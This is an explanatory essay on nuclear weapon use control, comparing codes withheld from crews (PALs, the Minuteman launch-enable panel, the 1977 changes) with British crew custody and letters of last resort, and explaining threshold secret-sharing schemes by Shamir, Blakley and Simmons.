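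In 2024 the Air Force stopped sending teams out for the annual code change. Noffsinger (2024), in *20AF completes first NAF-wide Remote Code Change*, reported that crews at all three missile bases had transmitted the new keys and codes from their control centres. The project began in 2004, and teams had to visit every silo once more to install the components for it. Post expected future changes at a wing to take two officers a single shift.

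A reprint of Noffsinger's article, *ICBM Launch Codes Changed Remotely* (2024), reports that the new method cuts the time silos are open by 1,800 hours a year across 450 sites, or four hours for each, and the time codes are in transit by 360 hours. An open silo gives an intruder or a dishonest technician a chance to reach the equipment, and codes in transit can go missing, so the new method removes a good deal of risk as well as work.

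The new method also lets someone, in principle, change a missile's code remotely. Someone who did this without authority could not launch the missile with the new code alone, but might stop it from accepting a genuine order. The 1996 rules required crews to send a halt command at once if they saw signs of unauthorized retargeting. The current version requires the same response to an unauthorized change of code or key.

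## The case for sending the unlock code only with the order

American law required the United States to keep possession of the nuclear weapons it stationed with its NATO allies. In late 1960 a subcommittee of the US Congress toured more than fifteen nuclear weapon sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) called the system of custody "fictional" in a letter to President Kennedy.

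The visitors had seen aircraft in Germany and Turkey loaded with American bombs and ready to take off, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. According to an account in *Nuclear Command and Control*, the only evidence of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. Someone asked the sentry at the German airfield what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to leave, and he said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist travelling with the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead, presumably because another pilot could replace a dead one.

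Chet Holifield, the congressman who led the tour, raised the problem with General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962). He said American custody was "just a token custody" and the weapons were for practical purposes in the hands of friendly nations. He worried about spies, saboteurs and a "Colonel's Revolt" in a country with an unstable government. Gunmen had recently put machine-gun bullets through the French president's car. At some air bases that year, the Americans kept track of the bombs but did not control who entered the fenced area around them, and they relied on the host country's troops to deal with intruders.

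During the tour Agnew had suggested an electronic lock, with Americans holding the master control. If the code is at a distant headquarters, the pilot can steal the aircraft and the bomb, but he can't set the bomb off. He also gains nothing by threatening the sentry, who doesn't know the code either. Banks use the same idea with safes that counter staff can't open.

### Whom Kennedy's order was meant to stop

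On 6 June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all the nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains the order (National Security Action Memorandum 160) and the advice behind it from Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner offered five programmes. The smallest covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft that were normally on alert, and engineers could finish it by June 1963. Kennedy chose the largest, which also covered American attack aircraft on carriers in European waters and would take until August 1964. The administration asked Congress for $23.3 million.

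Bellovin thinks the locks were meant to guard against allies and captors, while *Nuclear Command and Control* stresses rogue officers. Wiesner's memo bears on this disagreement, but the order of its aims is poor evidence of what worried the White House most. The list begins with "an individual psychotic" because Wiesner arranged it by technical difficulty, starting with the easiest problem, which he thought existing safeguards had already at least partly solved. His other three aims were to meet the legal and political requirements of American control, to stop American or allied forces from using weapons without authority in a crisis or a battle, and to make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it. He wrote that he had not tried to meet any particular one of the four.

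Bellovin's version doesn't fit the memo very well either, since the third aim explicitly includes American forces, and Wiesner thought the locks would "certainly deter" them. Kennedy's choice of the largest programme also counts against that version, because an ally or a Soviet army was unlikely to capture a bomb aboard an American carrier. There may also have been a diplomatic reason for the choice, since Holifield complained that the president's advisers were too concerned about treating everyone in the alliance alike.

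Bellovin's claim is easier to defend if he meant only the crews of long-range missiles in the United States, because Kennedy's order did not cover those missiles. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision about them until a feasibility report was ready.

*Nuclear Command and Control* is also wrong about the sequence of events. It presents Wiesner's investigation as a response to the Cuban missile crisis, which took place in October 1962, four months after the order. Congress needed little persuading that foreigners were a danger, although the textbook implies otherwise. The Joint Committee had been looking into locks for that reason since 1960. It thought Kennedy had gone too far. Holifield saw no need for locks on American ships, where they might cause delay.

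### Sending weapons out early

Military commanders had their own reason to accept locks, since the enemy might capture some of the weapons. Bellovin explains that West Germany's frontier could not be defended against a massive armoured invasion, but no government could admit to planning a retreat. NATO therefore relied on small nuclear weapons, including artillery shells and mines that a soldier could carry on his back. These had to be with the forward units, which the enemy might overrun in the first days of a war.

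Suppose an army keeps 100 nuclear shells in two depots, where two enemy bombs could destroy them all. If the army spreads the shells among 50 units, the enemy has to find and hit 50 targets, but a shell could also fall into the wrong hands at any of 50 places. If the chance of that is one in a thousand at each place, the risk of losing at least one shell rises from 0.2% to about 5%. Withholding the code doesn't reduce this risk, but a stolen shell would still be locked.

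If units receive the code only with the order, a president can disperse the weapons at the first sign of trouble and decide later whether anyone may use them. Without locks, he would have to make both decisions at once, and might keep the weapons in their depots too long for fear of what a unit might do. He can also hand over the code if the crisis gets worse. Wiesner pointed out that headquarters could release the combination to the American custodian in the field at any time, which would make the weapon as ready as it was before the lock was fitted. Taking a code back is harder, because someone has to change the lock.

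During the Cuban missile crisis, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not yet have PALs, so Kennedy could not keep them locked by withholding a code. On his orders, the Joint Chiefs told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission. That instruction depended on the commander acting in time, and the alliance would have lost the missiles if he had carried it out.

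It took a long time to fit the locks to every weapon. The National Security Council memorandum *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) made them one of the government's most urgent projects. Yet when two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, fought in 1974, the US secretary of defense learned that many of the smaller weapons still had no locks and that some of those countries' commanders wanted the weapons. Installing the remaining locks took another two years.

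Some weapons were also hard to lock. Wiesner's programme had no specific hardware for the Davy Crockett, a very small missile for use near the front, although such a weapon was among the easiest to capture. He also warned that no lock could fully protect a seized weapon unless the weapon destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. Withholding the code protects against a thief only for as long as the lock delays him. A disloyal crew watched by colleagues has much less time to take a weapon apart than a thief does.

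### The missile crews in 1977

Withholding the unlock codes for the Minuteman missiles was a precaution against their own crews, because neither allied pilots nor Soviet troops could seize missiles in the American Midwest. Until 1977, the crew's underground post contained everything needed to launch the missiles. A panel with eight numbered wheels held the launch-enable code (Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, and the Air Force dispute what the number was). An officer unlocked the missiles by turning a switch on the panel 45 degrees.

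A launch still needed a second crew's keys or, according to the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*, a "vote" from an airborne command centre. That protected against one bad crew but not against two crews (only four people) acting together.

The Strategic Air Command then made two changes "to prevent unauthorized launch" while one officer slept, according to its declassified history, quoted in Blair (2015). Under a programme called Rivet Save, it first removed the launch-enable code from the post, so the crew could no longer launch independently. Next, it installed a new panel that could unlock the missiles only after a crew member had set it to a code sent from outside in the emergency action message.

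The technical manuals support this account. According to Blair, checklists in the series dated back to 1962, but the March 1978 checklist was the first to mention an unlock code. It had a new step, 16A, in which a crew member set the wheels to the code before turning the switch. In peacetime the wheels were set to a meaningless sequence, P7 repeated six times. If the crew turned the switch without entering the right code, the missiles would not respond to any later launch command.

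The Los Angeles Times' *‘Peace Through Deterrence’ in Underground Bunkers* described the arrangement in 1988. It gave the code's length as 16 digits, but the setting in the 1978 manual has only 12 characters, so either the equipment had changed or the reporter was mistaken.

Unlike two-person control, the change kept the ten officers on duty in a squadron from firing their 50 missiles even if they all agreed to do it.

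Blair says the motive was to save money. Strategic Air Command wanted fewer missile officers, and because those who remained would be on duty more often, it decided to let them nap during their shifts. Crews had been sleeping on duty for years, he adds, in violation of the two-person rule, and the Air Force had ignored it. Permitting naps weakened the rule, so the Air Force needed a technical safeguard to compensate.

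The change in working hours fits Blair's explanation. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missle* records that crews in South Dakota moved to a single 24-hour shift in July 1977. A former officer recalled that crews had previously served 40-hour tours, alternating eight hours underground, where they were not supposed to sleep, with eight hours upstairs, where they could. *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*, on the specialist hobby site Nuclear Companion, puts the old tour at 36 hours and the cut in crew members at a third. An officer who spends 24 hours underground has to sleep there, and while he sleeps his partner is effectively alone.

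The practice has lasted. Airman's *In Silent Alert* (2013) describes an officer named Hall who took the controls while his partner slept and had become comfortable doing so after 17 shifts.

So the Air Force used the withheld code to replace part of an older safeguard, which made the net gain in safety smaller than the new panel would suggest. The panel made an unauthorized launch much harder, but it could not stop an officer from damaging equipment or ignoring an alarm while his partner slept. To prevent that, the Air Force still relied on the officer's character and on the chance that his partner would wake up.

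### Bombers and submarines

Withholding a code also suits aircraft that may have to take off quickly. When B-1 bombers were on alert, ground crews unlocked the PALs in their weapons before take-off, but a separate coded switch on the aircraft prevented the flight crew from releasing an armed weapon until they received a code. Commanders could therefore launch the bombers to escape an attack on their base without giving the crews the ability to use the weapons on their own.

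The case is weaker for submarines. No foreign troops guard their missiles, an enemy is unlikely to capture a submarine at sea, and a launch already requires most of the crew to take part. Radio contact is also difficult. For these reasons the Navy relied for decades on several keys and an elaborate procedure instead of putting PALs on its missiles. By 1997, however, it was planning a use-control system for its missile submarines, and it later added one that apparently resembles the coded switches on bombers.

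This gave the United States a uniform rule for its long-range forces, but it probably improved safety less for the Navy than for the Air Force. Four officers in two underground posts could once have launched Minuteman missiles without an order. A submarine captain who began the launch procedure without one would have had to deceive or persuade most of his crew.

### When no message arrives

The main objection is that a crew without a message can't fire, even if the president wants it to. Lemnitzer raised this in 1962. He accepted locks where foreigners might get hold of a weapon, but he did not want American forces to be unable to use their own weapons because a nuclear explosion had destroyed a headquarters or communications had failed. He told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the United States could be "disarmed in effect" by a device it had introduced too quickly. Holifield had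 reason to sympathize, since his group had found a base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the supreme commander in Paris.

Wiesner had already given part of the answer. He argued in the White House papers that headquarters could send the combination wherever it could send the order to fire, and that any system of control presumably had to be able to send that order. A crew that obeys its rules will not fire without an order, whether or not it has the code. If the order and the code arrive in one message, withholding the code until then only prevents a crew from firing without an order.

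That is almost right, but it assumes that the code arrives intact. A crew may be able to understand an order with a garbled letter, but one wrong digit makes a code unusable. If each digit of a twelve-digit code had a 1% chance of arriving wrong, about one message in nine would contain an unusable code. Sending the code twice would reduce the chance that both copies were unusable to a little over 1%, provided that the same interference didn't spoil both. The argument also assumes that the crew always needs a fresh order, but presidents have at times given commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. A commander with that authority but no code would be unable to use the weapons.

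The code can also be stored at more command posts, some in aircraft, so that losing one headquarters does not disarm the forces. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold the combination. American PAL codes have been distributed fairly widely, though not to the commanders of individual weapons.

Every additional command post is another place where someone could steal a code or use it to write a false order. But there can still be far fewer people to watch than if the crews had the codes. With five two-person crews for each 50 missiles, today's 450 silos need 90 officers on duty at a time, and many times that number over a year. A government can choose the staff of a few command posts more carefully and supervise them more closely.

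Extra posts help only if at least one survives and can still reach the crews. The British government worried that, under the American system, an attack that killed the president and all his lawful successors could leave a submarine commander unable to arm his missiles. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, this is why Britain keeps the arming material on board.

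## The case for leaving the means of release with the crew

A British missile submarine on patrol carries everything its crew needs to fire. In *United Kingdom*, Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who commanded two submarines and later worked on nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, explains that this is because a single heavy attack could overwhelm a country as small as Britain. An enemy might hope to kill the prime minister and any deputies, and to wreck so much of the communications network that nobody could send a firing order. If the submarine depended on a code from London, such an attack would disarm it without the enemy having to find it.

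Each prime minister writes a letter of instruction for the submarine's captain to open if Britain has been destroyed. The enemy doesn't know what the prime minister wrote. Even if he thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the prime minister ordered retaliation, he has to reckon with the same chance of losing his largest cities. The threat works even if the prime minister secretly told the captain to do nothing, but only because the captain could have carried out an order to retaliate.

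Supporters of this view also argue that if screened officers who watch each other can be trusted to wait for an order, a lock adds little protection and one more thing that can fail when the order comes. A supporter of central custody could answer that a crew might misbehave on any day of peacetime, while the lock does harm only in a war. But an enemy who expects the weapons to stay locked may be more willing to start that war. The disagreement is therefore about how far a government can trust its crews and how likely a code is to fail to reach them.

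### Eight zeros

The crews of American Minuteman missiles also had everything they needed for a launch in their underground posts until 1977, when the Air Force removed the launch-enable code from the posts. Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, claimed that until then the code had been 00000000. He said the Strategic Air Command had quietly chosen the zeros because it worried more that a safeguard would interfere with a wartime order than that a crew would launch without authorization.

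The first evidence is Blair's own testimony. He served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, according to the National Park Service's *Bruce Blair*. As a launch officer in Montana, he was responsible for ten Minuteman II missiles and had backup duty for another 40. He remembered the code and a checklist that required crews to make sure nobody had dialled anything except zeros. He was writing 30 years later, as a critic of nuclear policy, and had first-hand knowledge only of his own years of service. But thousands of other former officers could have denied this detail.

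The second is the technical manual for the Minuteman II, revised in June 1973. It has a picture of the launch-enable panel with all eight numbered wheels at zero, and an instruction to keep them there "under normal conditions". This proves little on its own, because the 1978 manual uses the same phrase about the meaningless P7 setting, so the zeros could have been a dummy setting too.

The launch checklist in the 1973 manual makes that unlikely. At step 5, a crew member was to move the switch to "enable". The checklist had no step for entering an unlock code, whereas the 1978 version did (step 16A). A crew that followed the 1973 checklist would have unlocked its missiles with the wheels still at zero.

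The comparison with 1978 has a gap, because that year's manual covers a different, newer missile, the Minuteman III. It is unlikely that this missile had always needed a code from outside, because the Strategic Air Command's history for 1977 describes the removal of the code from the control centres as a change to Minuteman in general.

### What the Air Force denied

The House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon about the zeros after press reports in 2013. The Pentagon replied that no one had ever used eight zeros to "enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), which took the quotation from Foreign Policy magazine. Blair's quotation from the same document reads "enable or launch". The crews' keys launched the missiles, and Blair had claimed only that the zeros unlocked them, so the extra words make little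 difference.

The denial contradicts that claim, but not the manual's picture of the wheels at zero or the missing step in the checklist. It also leaves open whether a crew could unlock its missiles without outside help. Both sides might be right about the number. According to the manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to a second panel, which sent the command to the missiles. If the first panel stored that code and the zeros on the wheels only released it, then no code of eight zeros ever reached a missile. This is conjecture, and it wouldn't be very reassuring even if true, because the crew could still unlock the missiles by turning a switch.

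The rest of the reply is true only of the period since 1977. According to Commonplace Facts (2020), a popular history site, the military told Congress that a crew must first enable a missile and that two control centres must then command it to launch, using codes that the centres do not store. Blair complained that the Air Force had illustrated its reply with the newer panel, which shows P7s, and had given Congress no hint that anything changed in 1977.

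On custody, the evidence favours Blair's claim that before 1977 the crews did not need a secret from anyone else to unlock their missiles. The evidence is strongest for the early 1970s. It is weaker for the 1960s, where it rests mainly on his statement that no earlier checklist in the series mentioned an unlock code.

Popular accounts have exaggerated the story. Gizmodo's *For 20 Years the Nuclear Launch Code at US Minuteman Silos Was 00000000* (2013) and Today I Found Out's *For Nearly Two Decades the Nuclear Launch Code at all Minuteman Silos* both overstate the length of time in their headlines. The first Minuteman missiles went on duty in 1962, so the zeros lasted 15 years at most. Robert McNamara stepped down as secretary of defense in 1968, and according to both articles the Strategic Air Command chose the zeros soon afterward, which leaves about nine years. The articles also refer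 to "all 50" missiles, which is the size of one squadron, when the force had 1,000. Versions that extend the zeros to every American nuclear weapon are wrong, because the story concerns only Minuteman.

Blair's column added to the confusion by calling the device a permissive action link (PAL). Bellovin replied that it was a lock on the launch equipment. The distinction makes the scandal somewhat smaller. Kennedy's 1962 order did not cover the Minuteman force, so the Strategic Air Command at most violated the spirit of the order. The locks inside warheads in Europe had their own codes.

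The zeros did not surprise Bellovin, who wrote that the Pentagon worried a great deal that a faulty lock or procedure might prevent the use of a weapon. But he thought the Pentagon had been wrong about Minuteman, because a 1977 article by Blair showed that outsiders might capture a missile site. In 2004 Blair reported the article and then the activation of the locks, as if the first had led to the second. The Strategic Air Command's history mentions only the sleeping officers. The article may have helped, but work on the new panels had probably begun before it appeared, because a few months would have been very little time to design them.

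### A few seconds saved

The best reason for leaving a code with the crew is that communications might not survive an attack, but this reason applies poorly to the Minuteman force. Official policy was to absorb the first wave of an attack and then retaliate. Blair (2014) quotes General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, as saying that the planners never accepted this policy and built a system that pushed the president towards launching before the first enemy warhead arrived.

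If the president gives the order that early, the command centres and radio links are still intact, and the code can travel with the order. The crew loses only the time it takes to set the wheels. Blair told the National Park Service that a crew could decode an order, open the safe, and arm, aim and fire its missiles in 60 seconds, so if setting eight wheels took ten seconds, the total would be 70.

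Keeping the code at the crew's post would have been much more valuable if the missiles had to wait out an attack and fire after the command centres were destroyed. Official policy assumed that kind of war, but the Strategic Air Command's planners were actually preparing for a different one. For that war, the Command seems to have gone without a safeguard against its own crews to save a few seconds.

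### A key for a bomb

Britain's WE 177 nuclear bomb, which entered service in 1966, had no code lock. The Royal Air Force (RAF) kept it until 1998, and the Royal Navy carried it for part of that time. In 2007 the BBC programme Newsnight reported that airmen armed the RAF's bombs by turning a key like a bicycle lock key, and that the bombs had no other security.

The programme showed papers from the National Archives. In its account of the broadcast, World Socialist Web Site (2007) quotes Solly Zuckerman, the government's chief scientific adviser, who told the defence secretary that any weapons would have to be under "some form of 'ironclad' control". An attempt to introduce code locks followed in 1966. The Navy replied that it would be "invidious" to suggest that its officers might "in difficult circumstances, act in defiance of their clear orders", and the government dropped the plan. The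 site is hostile to nuclear weapons and wrongly dates Kennedy's locks to 1960, before he was president, so its summary calls for some caution.

The Navy's reply, as quoted, is an appeal to honour. It gives no reason to think disobedience was unlikely, and it doesn't address theft at all. It is also hard to reconcile with what the Navy did soon afterwards, which suggests that it didn't trust its officers absolutely. Walker (2019), in *A History of the United Kingdom's WE 177 Nuclear Weapons Programme*, found in the archives that by 1970 officials had drawn up procedures for the bombs on ships. Each ship kept the arming keys and the tables for authenticating an order in a combination safe inside another combination safe, and applied a two-man rule.

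Newsnight's description may therefore be accurate about the bomb but misleading about the precautions around it. In *WE177*, a thread on a pilots' forum, an anonymous reply to Treble One describes similar precautions in the RAF. Nobody could be alone near a bomb, and custody passed by set steps from the store to the officer supervising the loading and then to the aircrew. The writer remembered one set of tools for each weapon: the key, an Allen key for setting how the bomb would drop and burst, and a gripper for removing the covers while wearing protective gloves. An anonymous post is weak evidence, but this one agrees with Walker's findings.

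Headquarters can keep a code a thousand miles away and send it by radio in a minute, but a key has to be near the bomb before the order comes. Somebody at the base therefore always has the means to arm the weapon, and only the safes and the two-man rule prevent it from being armed without an order.

The argument about a destroyed London is also weaker for bombs than for submarines. An aircrew would be at an airfield, with telephones and radios, until it took off. The RAF kept some of the bombs at Laarbruch in West Germany and earmarked others for Cyprus. An enemy might overrun those bases, and that same risk had persuaded the Americans to lock their own weapons in Europe. The argument for crew custody does not explain why American bombs in Germany needed coded locks but British ones did not.

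Parliament learned little about this. In April 1980 an MP asked what prevented the use of nuclear weapons by "accident, mistake or disobedience". According to Hansard (1980), the defence secretary, Francis Pym, answered that the government took the "most stringent measures" but declined to give details. He did say that the Navy's helicopters needed only the British government's authority to use British weapons, while the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, which would carry American weapons, needed authority from both governments.

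The RAF is due to return to such an arrangement. The British government announced in June 2025 that it would buy twelve F-35A aircraft to carry American B61-12 bombs. Jinks (2026), in *Resolution Tempered With Restraint*, notes that the bombs will stay under American control and custody until the US president authorizes their release, whereas Britain had reserved the right to take its WE 177s back from NATO and use them independently.

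### Two safes and a letter

According to Gower, British submarines have no PALs, "either physical or electronic", because of the policy of last resort. In normal circumstances an order still has to come from the prime minister. Two operators handle the message at every stage, starting in the prime minister's presence. On board, two officers other than the captain authenticate the message and decode it with two separate sets of cryptographic material that match those used in London. These checks show the crew that an order is genuine, but the missiles could be fired without them.

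The physical means of release are locked up. When Prime Minister Keir Starmer visited HMS Vanguard, the crew showed him where they store the launch key (The Japan Times, 2025). Each of the four submarines also carries a letter from the prime minister in a safe inside another safe, according to Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse*. All four letters are handwritten and contain the same instruction.

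A captain may open the letter only if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the government. Gower writes that the captain must first complete a long and exhaustive process, but does not describe it. The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* repeats the usual stories, in which the captain listens on several channels for the Navy and the ministry, and checks whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting its morning news programme. The wait is rumoured to be a few days. If so, Britain relies partly on delay for the protection that a code provides elsewhere, because a captain who wrongly believes that London has been destroyed has several days to pick up a signal and discover his mistake.

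Very little about the letters can be checked. The Guardian reported in 2016 that the prime minister's options were said to include retaliating, sailing to Australia, joining the Americans and leaving the decision to the captain. Pashby asked the ministry about this list under the Freedom of Information Act (*Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*, 2026). The ministry replied that it had no relevant documents, that old letters are not kept after a new prime minister replaces them, and that the Cabinet Office was responsible for the letters.

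It is not certain how old the practice is. Gower writes that last-resort procedures have existed for as long as the missile submarines. Robert Forsyth, a former submarine commander who served on the earlier Polaris boats and left the Navy in 1981, replied in a comment on the article that the letters came later. He wrote that in his time the captain and his second-in-command already knew what they would have to do. Both men could be right if the original procedures did not include a letter.

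Britain could fit coded locks and put the code in the inner safe with the letter. The captain could still fire after the loss of London, while someone who reached the missile controls but not the safe could not. But anyone who could open the safe could also open the lock, so the code would not hinder a captain and officers acting together.

### How far discipline goes

The ministry told Newsnight that launching a Trident missile takes a coordinated effort by key people in a crew of 150, and that with so many people involved, safeguards like PALs were "not relevant" on a submarine. This is a better argument than the Navy's appeal to honour in the 1960s, because it doesn't require every officer to be loyal.

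Most of the crew are little check on the captain, though, because they never see the message and have to take its authenticity on trust. During Starmer's visit, a horn sounded, the captain ordered the crew over the intercom to ready the missiles, and everyone went to battle stations for a drill. A captain who wanted to fire without an order would need to win over or deceive the two officers who authenticate messages and whoever else handles the keys and safes, but the rest of the crew would only have to believe him. Newsnight reported that crews learn to recognize and deal with a rogue commander, which helps if he behaves oddly but not if he sounds as he does in every exercise.

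Discipline is also a poor protection against an honest mistake. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. *Nuclear Command and Control* recounts that the captain thought war had started and that he should fire a nuclear torpedo. He needed the other two senior officers on board to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. Supporters of crew custody can fairly point out that the rule worked, but it depended on one man at a moment when nobody on board could ask Moscow whether there was a war. A code held in Moscow would have prevented the launch even if Arkhipov had agreed.

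Forsyth's comment raises the opposite danger. He and his fellow officer on a Polaris submarine had privately agreed not to fire unless they had positive signs that Britain was under attack. Gower was appalled and called this insubordination that had left a "gaping hole" in the security of Britain and NATO, though he allowed that Forsyth might be projecting later opinions onto his younger self. If the story is true, the argument from discipline failed in the case it is meant for, since the officers might not have carried out a valid order, and the government did not know. No arrangement of codes would have prevented this, because an officer who has the code can still refuse to use it.

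American missile crews are another kind of counterexample. *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*, from the nuclear security group NTI, recounts a 2014 investigation that found 34 officers cheating on their monthly proficiency tests. The Air Force eventually decertified 92 officers, about as many as the whole missile force has on duty at any one time. Cheating on a test is very different from launching a missile, but cheating on that scale suggests that colleagues helped one another or kept quiet, and two-person control depends on their not doing so. Suppose one officer in a thousand would take part in an unauthorized launch. Both members of a crew would then do so one time in a million if they decide independently, but one time in 10,000 if a disloyal commander can persuade his deputy one time in ten.

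The argument from discipline is therefore strongest for submarines, where many people have to cooperate and a message may never arrive. It is weaker for a missile post with two officers, and weakest for a bomb at an airfield with its key in a nearby safe.

### What a code that everyone knows still does

A code can help prevent accidental launches even when it's printed on a checklist instead of kept secret, because stray electricity can't enter it. According to the 1962 manual for early Minuteman crews, one type of alarm meant that about half of the conditions for a launch were already present, and a single further error or fault could start a countdown. The remedy was to recalibrate the missile, which held off a launch for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, Blair writes, the Strategic Air Command could only send a team to park a truck on the silo's lid, in the hope that the truck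 would fall in and crush the missile when the lid blew open.

Engineers reduce this kind of risk by making a weapon or its launcher respond only to an unusual pattern of signals. *Nuclear Command and Control* gives the usual length as 22 binary digits, which allows about four million patterns. A random burst of interference would match the correct pattern about once in four million times, whether or not the pattern was secret.

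Eight zeros is a bad unlock code, unless the equipment turned them into a less ordinary signal. A dead circuit or an untouched panel may well produce a row of zeros. Before 1977 the wheels also rested in the working position, so a crew member who turned the switch by accident could have unlocked the missiles. The later P7 setting removed that risk.

The zeros gave almost no protection against a person trying to launch. Two crews who agreed to launch already knew the setting, and an intruder could have found it in the unclassified manual, though he would still have needed the keys and a second control centre.

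A widely known code can also give false assurance to people who think it is secret. In January 2004 Blair asked McNamara about the locks on the Minuteman force. McNamara said confidently that he had personally seen to their installation and regarded them as essential to central control. When Blair told him that every crew had known the combination, McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged" and asked who had authorized it.

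## The case for dividing the code among several holders

A government can also divide an unlock code so that neither headquarters nor the crew has all of it. In a threshold scheme, n people hold one share each, and any k of them can use the code together, but no smaller group can. If five people hold shares and three shares are required, the others can still use the code after two holders die, and two traitors can't use it by themselves.

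In the earlier example of a hospital's morphine cupboard, copying the key reduced the risk of staff being locked out but raised the risk of misuse, while fitting a second lock did the reverse. A threshold scheme can reduce both risks at once if the holders are independent of one another.

### Halves and sums

If a code is divided by its digits, as with the early American locks, anyone who holds some of the digits has fewer combinations left to try. Splitting the code into random numbers that add up to it avoids this weakness.

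A code such as 4082 can be split between two officers by picking one number at random, say 7615, and choosing the other, 7477, so that the two add up to 4082 digit by digit, without carrying. The officer who holds 7615 can't use it to narrow down the code, because every possible code matches exactly one number his colleague might hold. If the colleague's number were 0000, the code would be 7615, and if it were 2384, the code would be 9999. The officer's chance of guessing the code is therefore one in 10,000, the same as a stranger's.

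When a code is divided among several holders, nobody has to know the whole code, even at the start. *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes* (Ingemarsson and Simmons, 1991) describes a vault with two controllers. Each controller secretly enters a random number while setting up the lock, and the lock adds the numbers to make a combination that neither controller ever sees.

Any number of people can split a code in this way, but all of them have to be there to use it. If each of seven holders is absent three nights in ten, all seven are available on only 8% of nights.

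Ordinary locks can enforce a rule that requires only some of the holders, but doing so can take an impractical number of locks and keys. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. For every group of five, there must be a lock that none of them can open. Two different groups can't share a lock, because together they contain at least six people, who would then be unable to open the cabinet. There are 462 ways to choose five people out of eleven, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

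### Shamir's curve

Adi Shamir, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a curve instead of locks. In his scheme, the secret is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, so any three holders can reconstruct it and find the secret, but two can't.

Suppose the secret is 42 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The person who makes the shares, called the dealer, picks two random numbers, say 17 and 29, and writes

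f(x) = 42 + 17x + 29x²

The dealer keeps only the remainder of each result after dividing by 101, a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of holders. Holder 1 gets f(1), which is 42 + 17 + 29 = 88. Holder 2's sum is 42 + 34 + 116 = 192, which leaves a remainder of 91. Holders 3, 4 and 5 get 51, 69 and 44.

To recover the secret, holders 1, 3 and 5 add 15 times the share of holder 1 to 3 times the share of holder 5, then subtract 10 times the share of holder 3. The terms with 17 cancel (15 − 30 + 15 = 0), as do the terms with 29 (15 − 90 + 75 = 0), leaving 8 times the secret (15 − 10 + 3 = 8). With their shares, the sum is 1,320 − 510 + 132 = 942, which leaves a remainder of 33 when divided by 101. The secret is therefore 42, the only number from 0 to 100 that gives the same remainder when multiplied by 8 and divided by 101 (8 × 42 = 336 = 3 × 101 + 33). Any other three holders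 would use different multipliers and get the same answer.

If holder 5 stays away, the other two know everything in that sum except his share. A share of 44 would make the secret 42, a share of 13 would make it 43, and a share of 33 would make it 0. Because 101 is prime, each of the 101 possible values of his share gives a different secret. The dealer chose 17 and 29 at random, so all 101 secrets are equally likely, and a faster computer would not help the two holders narrow them down.

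This works only with remainders. In ordinary arithmetic with positive numbers, holder 1 would know that the secret was at most 88.

A twelve-digit code would need a prime above a trillion, and each share would be about as long as the code. Shamir also showed how to give some people more weight. In his example, a company's machine signs cheques when it receives three shares. If the president holds three shares, each vice-president two and each other executive one, the president can sign alone, a vice-president needs one colleague, and three ordinary executives can sign together.

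### Ministers and generals

G. R. Blakley independently published a geometric method in the same year. *Nuclear Command and Control* illustrates the idea with an imaginary British rule under which, if the prime minister were assassinated, two cabinet ministers, three generals, or one minister and two generals could arm a weapon.

A code of 5 can be split among several ministers by treating it as the point (0, 0, 5), five units up a vertical axis. Each minister gets a different point on a random line through (0, 0, 5). Two ministers holding (1, 2, 6) and (2, 4, 7) can subtract one point from the other to get (1, 2, 1), then subtract that from (1, 2, 6) to reach (0, 0, 5). One minister alone can't work out the code, because lines through his point meet the axis at every height.

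Next, lay a random plane through the whole line and give each general a point on the plane. Three generals can work out the plane and see where it cuts the axis. A minister's point also lies on the plane, so he can stand in for a general. Two generals alone learn nothing, because the planes through their two points cut the axis at every height. (A real system would again use remainders.)

TU Berlin's *Blakley's Scheme and Alternative Constructions* describes Blakley's version, in which each share is a plane and the secret is the point where the planes meet, as two walls and a floor meet in the corner of a room. If the code consists of all three coordinates of that point, each holder can limit his search to points on his own plane, much as holding half the code would narrow it. Using only one coordinate as the code avoids this. Engineers mostly use Shamir's method, in which each share is a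 single number.

### Colonels, majors and a missile battery

In the late 1980s Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, studied what armed forces and banks would need beyond a plain k-of-n rule. His example was a missile that any two colonels or any three majors can unlock. With a separate scheme for each rank, one colonel and two majors could not unlock it, which he thought commanders would find absurd. Shamir's weights would solve this, but the highest-ranking people would have to guard the most numbers. In *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, Simmons (1990) preferred geometric arrangements like the one for ministers and generals, in which everyone holds a single point.

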